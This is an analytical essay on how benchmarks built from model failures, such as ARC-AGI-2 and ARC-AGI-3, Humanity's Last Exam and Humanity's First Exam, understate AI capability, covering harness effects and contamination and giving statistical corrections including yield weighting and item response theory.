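Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. The 26 points it missed are weak evidence of anything it can't do, because errors in the answer key probably limit even a perfect model to between 75% and 85%. Of the questions with a correct answer key, Fable 5.2 got about 87% right if the limit is 85%, and nearly all of them right if the limit is 75%.

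### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has a more reliable record because the ARC Prize Foundation verifies the official scores. The table shows scores for single commercial models without extra software written for the puzzles. The first score comes from the ARC-AGI-2 paper, the second from ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's contest, and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers June to November 2026.

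| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The best score rose from 3% to 89% in about 13 months. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it passed the success rate of an individual person, which is 60% to 75% depending on how it is counted. Regression to the mean can't explain the rise, because the makers didn't choose the tasks based on which ones language models failed.

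In December 2025 ARC Prize also verified a score of 54% from the company Poetiq, which had wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in its own software. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the software has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and corrects mistakes, then combines several runs. Because the 54% relies on this added software, it belongs in a separate series from the scores of models alone. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and the wrapped version cost about $31 per task.

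Some recent models still score about as low on ARC-AGI-2 as the 2025 models did. In October 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%. By then the best models no longer failed the test, although many others did. ARC-AGI-2 has nearly stopped separating the top models, and ARC-AGI-1 already has. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

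The Kaggle contest provides another series of scores, under much tighter limits. Entrants' programs run offline, so they can't call commercial models, and the tasks come from a private set that ARC Prize doesn't send to outside companies. In 2025 the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per task. A year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Four teams passed 85%, the target given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026).

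The gap between the best contest entry and the best commercial model fell from about 14 points at the end of 2025 to about 5 a year later. The two kinds of system face different sets of tasks, but the makers had balanced the sets so that people found them almost equally hard. By December 2026, a program with far less computing power could apparently match most of the commercial models' ability to solve these puzzles.

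### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 needs two columns because its scores come from two setups. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses features that the developer built for the model, which also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's features.

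The table gives official scores on games that ARC Prize has not published. The May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the October and November figures are from Faisal.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best of four leading models | 0.5% | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
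| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz gives 79% instead of 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). With either figure, the standard column alone shows a rise from almost nothing to about 80% in eight months. ARC Prize's results page lists only one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and omits the harness. That figure is the standard score for GPT-5.6 but the adapter score for Gemini 4 Argon, so plotting the page's figures together mixes two different tests.

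The adapter exists because of a dispute in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on simple-looking games when the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

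OpenAI then tested the model on the 25 public games. With the official harness, it scored 13.3%. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. From the game logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% under the same scoring rule. The official scores of 7.8% for the model and 100% for humans imply a gap of 92 points, but on the public games, with its usual memory, the model scored about 10 points below the estimated average tester.

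Chollet accepted much of this. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they were open to every customer and testers reported the settings and the cost.

The September results support OpenAI's claim. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, and it did better at "none" (35.2%) than at "low". With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. At the highest setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain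 more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Outside teams had shown much earlier that the harness mattered. On launch day, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36% on the public games inside the company's own agent software and about 0.2% without it. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% this way.

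ARC Prize verified neither result. Zeng and colleagues used the second model to rerun every game on which the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two tries raises an average even if the second model is no stronger. This could hardly turn a score near zero into 99%, but it makes the 99% an upper estimate. Their harness would also fail Chollet's criterion if they designed it around the format of these games.

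In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 might be an artifact that would disappear once models had better memory. Within two months, it was clear that memory accounted for much of the gap, though models also improved a great deal without better memory.

### The BIG-Bench Hard precedent

Researchers had already seen a low score rise after a change of method. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that many research groups wrote to test the limits of language models. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) selected 23 tasks on which no model in earlier evaluations had beaten the average human rater, and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. They chose whole tasks rather than single questions, so the models could still answer many of the questions correctly.

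The earlier evaluations had given models a few solved examples and asked for the answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues used examples that worked through the problem step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. With it, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, without any new training. Many of the tasks needed several steps of reasoning, which the old prompts hadn't let the models write out.

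This case is fairly similar to ARC-AGI-3. In both, the low scores were real measurements of a model under particular conditions, but people could easily mistake them for measurements of the model itself. Selecting hard tasks makes this mistake more likely, because it also selects the tasks where the usual conditions suit models worst.

### How successor tests kept low scores in view

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*, and ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026. The next table uses the contest's 85% target as the threshold for calling any of the tests solved, though this choice is arbitrary.

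| Test | Launch | Early score | First official score of 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | June 2026 at the latest | At most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% | None by early December 2026 | More than 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | None published | September 2026 | About 5 months |

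Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, and the public version of o3 scored 3% on it.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, leading systems scored between 0% and 4%. A year later, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The launch scores alone don't show that, between the two launches, the best single-model score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to at least 38%. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and will focus it on inventing new ideas. If the first scores are again close to zero, it will be hard to tell from them whether models have improved since ARC-AGI-3.

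This sequence resembles the earlier example of models A and B, but ARC Prize did not refilter a fixed pool. Each new test was harder or different in ways that would have affected scores even without any selection. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-3 then added exploration and unstated goals. A score near zero in 2026 therefore meant only that models were bad at something other than what ARC-AGI-2 had tested, or at least at doing it inside that harness, not that the earlier weakness had returned.

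Slow publication had a similar effect for Humanity's Last Exam. The makers released the test in early 2025, but the study appeared in Nature in January 2026. Riemer and Peter's article from that week has "AI is failing" in its headline, and the first scores it gives are the adversary models' from the year before. The top score had since risen almost fivefold, to 38.3%, but they report that much further down. They also explain that the makers rejected questions the models could answer and intended the scores to be low, so the article as a whole is fair. A reader who stopped early would have learned only how AI performed a year before.

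Scientific papers are prone to the same problem even when their authors keep up with the field. The 2026 edition of the ARC-AGI-2 paper still has the table from May 2025 in which no system scores above 3%.

### Did developers train for the tests?

Scores might also have risen because developers trained their models for these particular tests. Riemer and Peter take this view of Humanity's Last Exam, comparing developers to students cramming for an exam. They argue that the models have merely become better at the kinds of questions the benchmark contains.

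The best direct evidence that a model has trained on benchmark material comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Models receive these puzzles as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. ARC Prize's instructions to the model mention neither the benchmark nor the colours. Yet in its written reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data.

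That is strong evidence of exposure, but knowing that 3 is green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The color code is public, and a model trained on much of the web could learn it without anyone intending it to. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that familiarity with the data is helping models on both tests. They can't tell whether developers intended this or how many points it adds.

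Developers can train a model for the test even if the official tasks are secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The model would never see a secret task but would have practised on something close to most of them. The foundation concludes that private tasks must differ in kind from the public examples for a test to measure how well a model handles something new.

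Three small systems give a rough idea of what practice on puzzles can achieve without broad ability:

- CompressARC starts from nothing on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's own examples. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.
- The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 8%. Commercial language models have many thousands of times more.
- A model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

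None of these could hold a conversation, so a score of 36% doesn't require general ability. NVARC's winning entry in 2025 also relied heavily on artificial training puzzles. A large part of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 could in principle have come from specialised practice. The contest result of 91.25% shows only that Chen's program had not memorised the answers.

The first ARC-AGI-3 scores seemed to support the sceptics. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If models had learned to reason about unfamiliar puzzles, some of that ability should have carried over to unfamiliar games. OpenAI's experiment weakens this argument for GPT-5.6, since much of the shortfall came from the harness. The argument is stronger for some smaller models. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Either heavy practice on grid puzzles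 or poor memory in long games could explain this gap.

For the leading models, ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence against the sceptics. ARC Prize (2026) keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, and the designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not published. However, developers had access to the 25 public games from March and could have generated thousands of imitations. On the same harness, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. That gap is consistent with some tuning to the public set, but the public games may simply be easier.

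But training can't explain why scores differ between harnesses. GPT-5.6 went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the same games with a different harness and no change to the model. Opus 4.6 was finished before ARC-AGI-3 came out, so its developer could have trained it on the few games from the 2025 preview but not on the rest. Symbolica still scored 36% with it on the first day. Unless Symbolica's software did most of the problem-solving, the model already had a good part of the ability that its official score of nearly zero seemed to rule out.

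Outside the tests, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. A single run is weak evidence, but together with the solution of an open mathematical problem, it makes a purely test-specific improvement hard to believe. General ability probably rose a lot, and practice on ARC-like puzzles probably raised the scores further by an unknown amount, more on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3.

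The corrected answer keys for Humanity's Last Exam can be used to check whether models memorised the published answers. A model that had memorised them would score higher on the revised questions when graded against the original answers, mistakes included. But all seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored far higher against the corrected ones. This doesn't rule out practice on similar questions, and it covers only models from early 2026 or before. Scores on the makers' private questions would be a more direct test.

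## Can a filtered benchmark still reveal a lasting weakness?

A filtered benchmark can reveal a lasting weakness, but only if researchers keep running it on new models after its release, because its first scores can't show whether a failure will last. There is still a serious argument for building tests out of failures. One test in the ARC series stayed hard for about five years while developers scaled up language models enormously.

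### The "residual gap"

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general human-level intelligence, which *ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Because this definition covers every skill, a single clear exception is enough to show that a system doesn't meet it. Benchmark builders therefore look for tasks that models are likely to fail, since a representative sample would consist mostly of tasks that models already do well. They have to look somewhere new each time models improve.

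In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that this search would end when creating tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". He expected o3 to score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 3%. A failure that a designer predicts is better evidence of a real weakness than one found by trying thousands of questions, although Chollet already had some early test results when he predicted this one.

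This argument can show that a gap exists, but "measuring" it also requires knowing its size. The same post reports that the preview version of o3 solved 91.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. That left about 34 tasks, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people. If someone had published those 34 as a new benchmark, o3's score of zero would have been accurate, but only the 91.5% shows how many tasks of this kind o3 could solve.

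The series may also be moving away from Chollet's own criterion, that tasks be easy for people and hard for AI. After GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Ordinary people don't find either of these easy. If the next test requires them, a low score won't show that tasks meeting Chollet's criterion still exist. The change might mean that such tasks are getting harder to find, and the yield would help show whether they are.

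### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to 2024

The strongest evidence of a lasting weakness comes from ARC-AGI-1, whose makers do not describe filtering its tasks against models. Its private test set stayed the same from 2019 onwards. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 contest, and that GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks. Four years later GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored only 5% on a hidden set. The best contest entries, which relied on program search, improved from 20% to 33% over the same period.

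HellaSwag and ARC-AGI-1 both date from 2019, but only HellaSwag was filtered. Scaling up language models led to GPT-4, which nearly solved HellaSwag but scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Selection at launch can't explain why ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult, since even a strict filter loses much of its effect as models change.

The foundation's explanation is that a language model answering directly can reuse patterns from its training but can't work out a rule it has never seen. Models that reason at length before answering partly overcome this. The o3 preview scored 75.7% at about $26 per task, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest models that don't reason at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the weakness in these models has outlasted the benchmark's main period of use.

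The explanation also led to a good prediction. In their report on the 2024 contest, which covers events up to 5 December, Chollet and colleagues expected every leading AI system to adopt program writing and related kinds of search within one to two years. The o3 result came on 20 December. Chollet thinks o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, though he says this is speculation.

However, the five years may overstate the models' weakness, because much of it was in how people were using them. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This raised the score on the hidden set from 5% to 43% without any change to the model. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, costing millions of dollars.

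Lack of effort may also have prolonged the weakness. Total prize money was $20,000 in 2020 and $100,000 in each of the next two contests. In 2024 it passed $1 million, and the top contest score rose by more than 20 points in five months. The o3 preview had also trained on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so its score reflected both better reasoning and practice on the format. The benchmark's makers had published those puzzles for people and systems to learn from, but GPT-4o may not have had the same practice.

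Chollet and colleagues went further and concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. Low scores on a test of grid puzzles can't establish that, however long they last. In a 2025 comment on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet calls ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of its kind and says that failing it signifies a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. GPT-4o failed the test when answering directly, but programs it wrote solved 43% of the tasks. Chollet's description fits the model much better when it answers directly than when it writes programs.

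### How failures become general limits

Readers often draw broader conclusions from a filtered test than its makers do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses "underclaiming" to mean making current AI systems seem much less capable than they are. Some of the examples involve ANLI, a language-inference test whose writers tried to fool particular models. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited its results as showing that language models ignore negation, and Hidey and colleagues (2020) cited them as showing that models find numerical reasoning difficult. Neither paper mentioned that the test's items were chosen because a model had failed them.

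Bowman argues that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", and points out that a person could be tested the same way. People who label language data often disagree about matters of judgement, so even a careful annotator sometimes differs from the majority. A test made up of only the items where they differed would give that annotator 0%, but the score wouldn't show that the annotator couldn't read.

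Scores from models that played no part in the selection can still be informative, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for them. GPT-5.5 solved 60% of the OpenBioRQ questions that three other models had failed twice, and those questions were harder than average for other models. A low score from an outside model is harder to interpret, since it may share the mistakes of the models used to select the questions. Bowman also treats comparing models as a separate question from interpreting their absolute scores.

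Failures can also seem permanent when papers cite old results that newer models have improved on. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that automatically altered reading-comprehension questions fooled leading systems but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered questions, which halved the errors. Yet Linzen (2020) cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

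This delay was common. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference, and none studied a model newer than summer 2019. Developers have an incentive to repeat their old models' successes on new models, but much less reason to repeat the failures. Readers of the literature therefore compare the achievements of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones.

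Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. GPT-4o's score of 5% on ARC-AGI-1 does well by this standard, because the model was among the leaders and the puzzles predated it by five years. The first scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* also came from leading models, but its organisers had used several of those models to reject questions. ARC-AGI-2 is in between, since its designers targeted the weaknesses of reasoning models but didn't check each task against one.

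### Humanity's First Exam

Filtering a benchmark for model failures doesn't always produce low scores. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of easy questions, contains only questions built around a recorded model failure, yet the best models get at least 96% right on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues first collected social-media posts showing elementary errors by new models, and used these and other examples to define 23 narrow skills. For each skill they wrote new questions, called seeds. A seed had to meet three conditions:

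- It tested a single skill.
- At least one of five models made at least one error on it in four tries. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5.
- Reviewers judged it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong.

A total of 321 seeds met these conditions. The finished test has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

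This filter is very lenient, because the five models make 20 tries in total and a question passes if even one try is wrong. If each model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and their errors are independent, the question has a 64% chance of passing. Under the rule for exact-match questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a question this easy would almost never have passed.

This makes a large difference in the following invented example. Suppose five equally able models face a pool of 1,000 questions. Each model has a 99% chance of correctly answering each of 900 questions, an 80% chance for each of another 80, and a 5% chance for each of the last 20. The table shows how one of these models would do on new tries at the questions kept by each kind of filter.

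| | Whole pool | Lenient filter: at least one error in 20 tries | Strict filter: all five models fail one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions left | 1,000 | 263 | About 15 |
| Right on a single try | 96% | 86% | 5% |
| Right four times in a row | 90% | 72% | Less than 0.1% |

The models and the pool are the same in all three columns, yet one builder could truthfully report a score of 86% and another 5%. A reader who knew only the scores would infer two very different levels of ability.

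### How much of the reliability gap comes from the filter?

The lenient filter in the example also makes the models look less consistent. In the whole pool, the share of questions they answer correctly once is 6 points higher than the share they answer correctly four times in a row. After filtering, the gap is 14 points, so more than half of it comes from the selection. The filter removes most of the questions the models always answer correctly and keeps almost all of those they sometimes get wrong.

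The size of this effect on Humanity's First Exam depends on what share of candidate seeds drew no error. The top five models average 85.8% on the 16-answer measure, so they miss 14.2% of the families. If one in five candidates had drawn an error, and models were always right on families built from the rest, the top models would miss about 3% of families in the full pool. If half had drawn an error, they would miss about 7% under the same assumption.

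The filter probably affects the newest models less than the five used for filtering. GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads with 92.4%, wasn't one of those five, so the filter lowers its score only to the extent that it makes the same mistakes they do. Another part of the gap is due to the strict scoring, which requires 16 right answers in a row. Astra gets 97.8% of single tries right. If its errors were random and independent across all the questions, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time and miss 30% of the families. It misses only 7.6%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Those families are better evidence of specific weaknesses than scattered errors would be.

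It's less clear that the models are worse than people. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and the best models score higher than that. If people's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors also tend to fall on particular questions. A fair comparison would require people to answer all the variants repeatedly, under the same all-or-nothing rule.

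The result for vision is more convincing. Visual errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include images. Even if every other error occurred on a text-only question, models would still make about twice as many errors per question with an image as per question without one. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two most common kinds of visual error are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

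The filter could have affected that ratio, because the writers chose which skills to cover and then kept seeds that drew errors. But Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Both kinds of seed went through the same filter, so selection probably doesn't explain this gap. The gap suggests that models often misread the picture, and that reasoning longer from a wrong reading helps little.

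Rojas raises the concern that small errors add up when a model works through many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a task with 23 independent steps would fail slightly more often than not. However, the 97% comes from questions built around failures, and the steps in ordinary work may be easier or harder. The calculation shows why reliability matters, but it can't predict how often an AI agent will fail at a real job.

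### Which inferences hold

A filtered test can prove that a model fails at something, but only if the answer key is correct and the model gets enough tries to rule out bad luck. Even then, we can safely conclude only that the model usually fails under those conditions. The language model that Xu and colleagues studied eventually solved seven of the problems it had failed 128 times in a row.

The same test can't show how common the failure is. Measuring that requires the model's results on the whole candidate pool, or on a sample of the tasks people give it. A model that misses 14% of the families in Humanity's First Exam doesn't necessarily fail 14% of everyday requests.

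To show that a weakness lasts, researchers need one of two kinds of evidence. The first is a fixed test on which new models keep scoring low under comparable conditions. ARC-AGI-1 provides this evidence for models that answer directly, but ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 don't, because their top scores rose steeply within months. The second is that the share of candidate questions that pass the filter doesn't fall as models improve, provided that the builders draw on similar candidate pools and use the same filter. Near-zero scores from the newest models on a new test don't show that a weakness lasts.

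A weakness that has lasted for years can still end. ARC-AGI-1 had been hard for five years when o3 passed 85%. To forecast that a weakness will continue, we need a reason why the available methods can't overcome it, and we need to test that reason as methods change.

Humanity's First Exam is too new to show that the weakness it measures is lasting, although Rojas already calls it persistent. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, so they are suitable for testing future models. It is also running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that models still get wrong, and the winning entries are expected to shape later versions. If DeepMind replaces questions as models solve them, scores could stay below 100% indefinitely, even as models improve. If it also keeps testing models on the original 544, low scores on the visual families a few years from now would be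 good evidence of a lasting weakness.

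## How can builders and readers correct for the filter?

Most corrections for a model-failure filter need records that only a test's builders have, such as how many candidate questions they wrote and which models failed each one. Readers can make a few corrections from published scores. Models' scores on the questions the builders threw away would be the most useful information to have.

### Publish the yield and test a sample of rejected items

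A model's accuracy on the whole candidate pool is a weighted average of two scores:

pool accuracy = yield × score on kept items + (1 − yield) × score on rejected items

Builders normally publish only the score on the kept items. To supply the rest, they can:

1. Count the distinct candidates and how many of them survived the filter.
2. Draw a random sample of the rejected items and check the official answers.
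3. Run each model afresh on the kept items and on the sample.
4. Put the results into the formula.

The table does this for the invented pool of 1,000 questions from earlier, with model A as the adversary and model B as the later, better model.

| | Kept questions | Rejected questions | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |
| A's score | 7% | 88.7% | 78% |
| B's score | 54% | 96.5% | 91% |

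For B, the sum is 0.136 × 54% + 0.864 × 96.5%, or about 91%. B solves 131 more questions in the pool than A, and 67 of those were rejected, so someone who saw only the published test would miss about half of the improvement.

The sample can be small, since 200 rejected questions would usually put the estimate for B within about two points of the true figure. Checking the answers takes fairly little work because an adversary has already arrived at the official answer to each rejected question. But step 3 needs a fresh run. If the builders filtered with one model and one try, that model got every rejected question right in the filtering run, so reusing that run would give it a score of 100%.

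The yield alone usually isn't enough to work out a model's accuracy on the full pool. Without B's score on the rejected questions, its 54% on the kept questions and the 13.6% yield only place its pool accuracy between 7% and 94%. The exception is a filter that uses one model and one try, since that model's pool accuracy in the filtering run is exactly 1 minus the yield.

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts got past the models, a yield of about 19%. At least one of up to six models was right on each of the other 81%. The best model must therefore have been right on at least a sixth of those, so its overall score was between about 14% and slightly more than 81%. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the finished test. The formula puts its overall score at about 42% if it solved half of the rejected attempts, and about 74% if it solved nine in ten.

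Even with o1's actual score on the rejected attempts, this calculation would only be suggestive, because the attempts were not all distinct questions. If the 70,000 attempts came from 30,000 questions, the yield would be 43% and the corrected scores would be lower. On the other hand, the contributors were trying to stump the models for prize money, so their questions were probably harder than those experts would write for other purposes, and models would probably score higher on an ordinary set of expert questions.

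Builders can avoid needing a separate sample by leaving some easy questions in the test. If every candidate question had a known, nonzero chance of selection, readers can weight each question by one divided by that chance and estimate the pool score from the test alone. Suppose the builders in the example keep all 136 survivors and a random tenth of the rejected questions. B scores 70% on this mixed test. Counting each rejected question ten times brings the estimate back to 91%.

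Some builders have nearly done this. The SMART Filtering study kept a random tenth of the items that all seven of its models found easy, so each of those items should count ten times. M-GATE kept 9% of the candidates that no model got wrong and 95% of those that four or five models got wrong. If the selection within each group was random, the weights would be about 11 and 1.05. Weighting adds noise, because a single chance error on an easy item also counts ten or eleven times. It also can't correct a test such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, which didn't keep a share of the easy questions.

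### Name and date the adversary models

A model that served as an adversary is at a disadvantage on the finished test, and experiments have found the same for models that share its pretraining. Builders can help readers allow for this by publishing the exact version of each adversary, the date of the filtering, the settings, the number of tries and which adversaries failed each item. Readers can then limit their comparisons to models that took no part in the filtering. They can't do this for FrontierScience because its makers didn't name the adversaries.

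The bias can be large. Suppose a model C is as accurate as A on the invented pool, and the two models' results correlate at 0.45, which is typical of the current models measured in one earlier study. If builders filter the pool with a single try by A, A scores 23% on a rerun and C scores 43%. A leaderboard would show C 20 points ahead even though the two models are equally accurate on the full pool, and it would show A ahead if the builders had filtered with C instead.

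Builders who used several adversaries can correct for the filter by scoring each one only on items that the others selected. In the example, A and C would each score 43% on the test built against the other. To do this, the builders need to keep every item that at least one adversary failed, even if another solved it.

Readers can also use the date to work out which models may have learned some of the answers, since only those trained after the questions went public could have done so.

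Leaving out the adversary models makes comparisons fairer, though the other models may still share the adversaries' mistakes to different degrees. Even then, the score doesn't estimate accuracy on the unfiltered pool of questions.

### Put old and new tests on one scale

The launch scores of successive tests aren't comparable, but researchers can link the tests if some models have taken more than one of them. The usual method is item response theory, which came from educational testing, where different students often sit different exams. Its basic equation is

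P(model solves item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, that chance is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 12% for a model two units below.

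Researchers estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the results. In Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on them.

The index applies the same equation to whole benchmarks, using a model's average score in place of its chance of solving one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). The same improvement in a model can therefore raise its score much more on one test than on another.

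Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models. The list includes both tests built from models' failures, such as Humanity's Last Exam, HellaSwag and ANLI, and tests whose items were not individually filtered against language models, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

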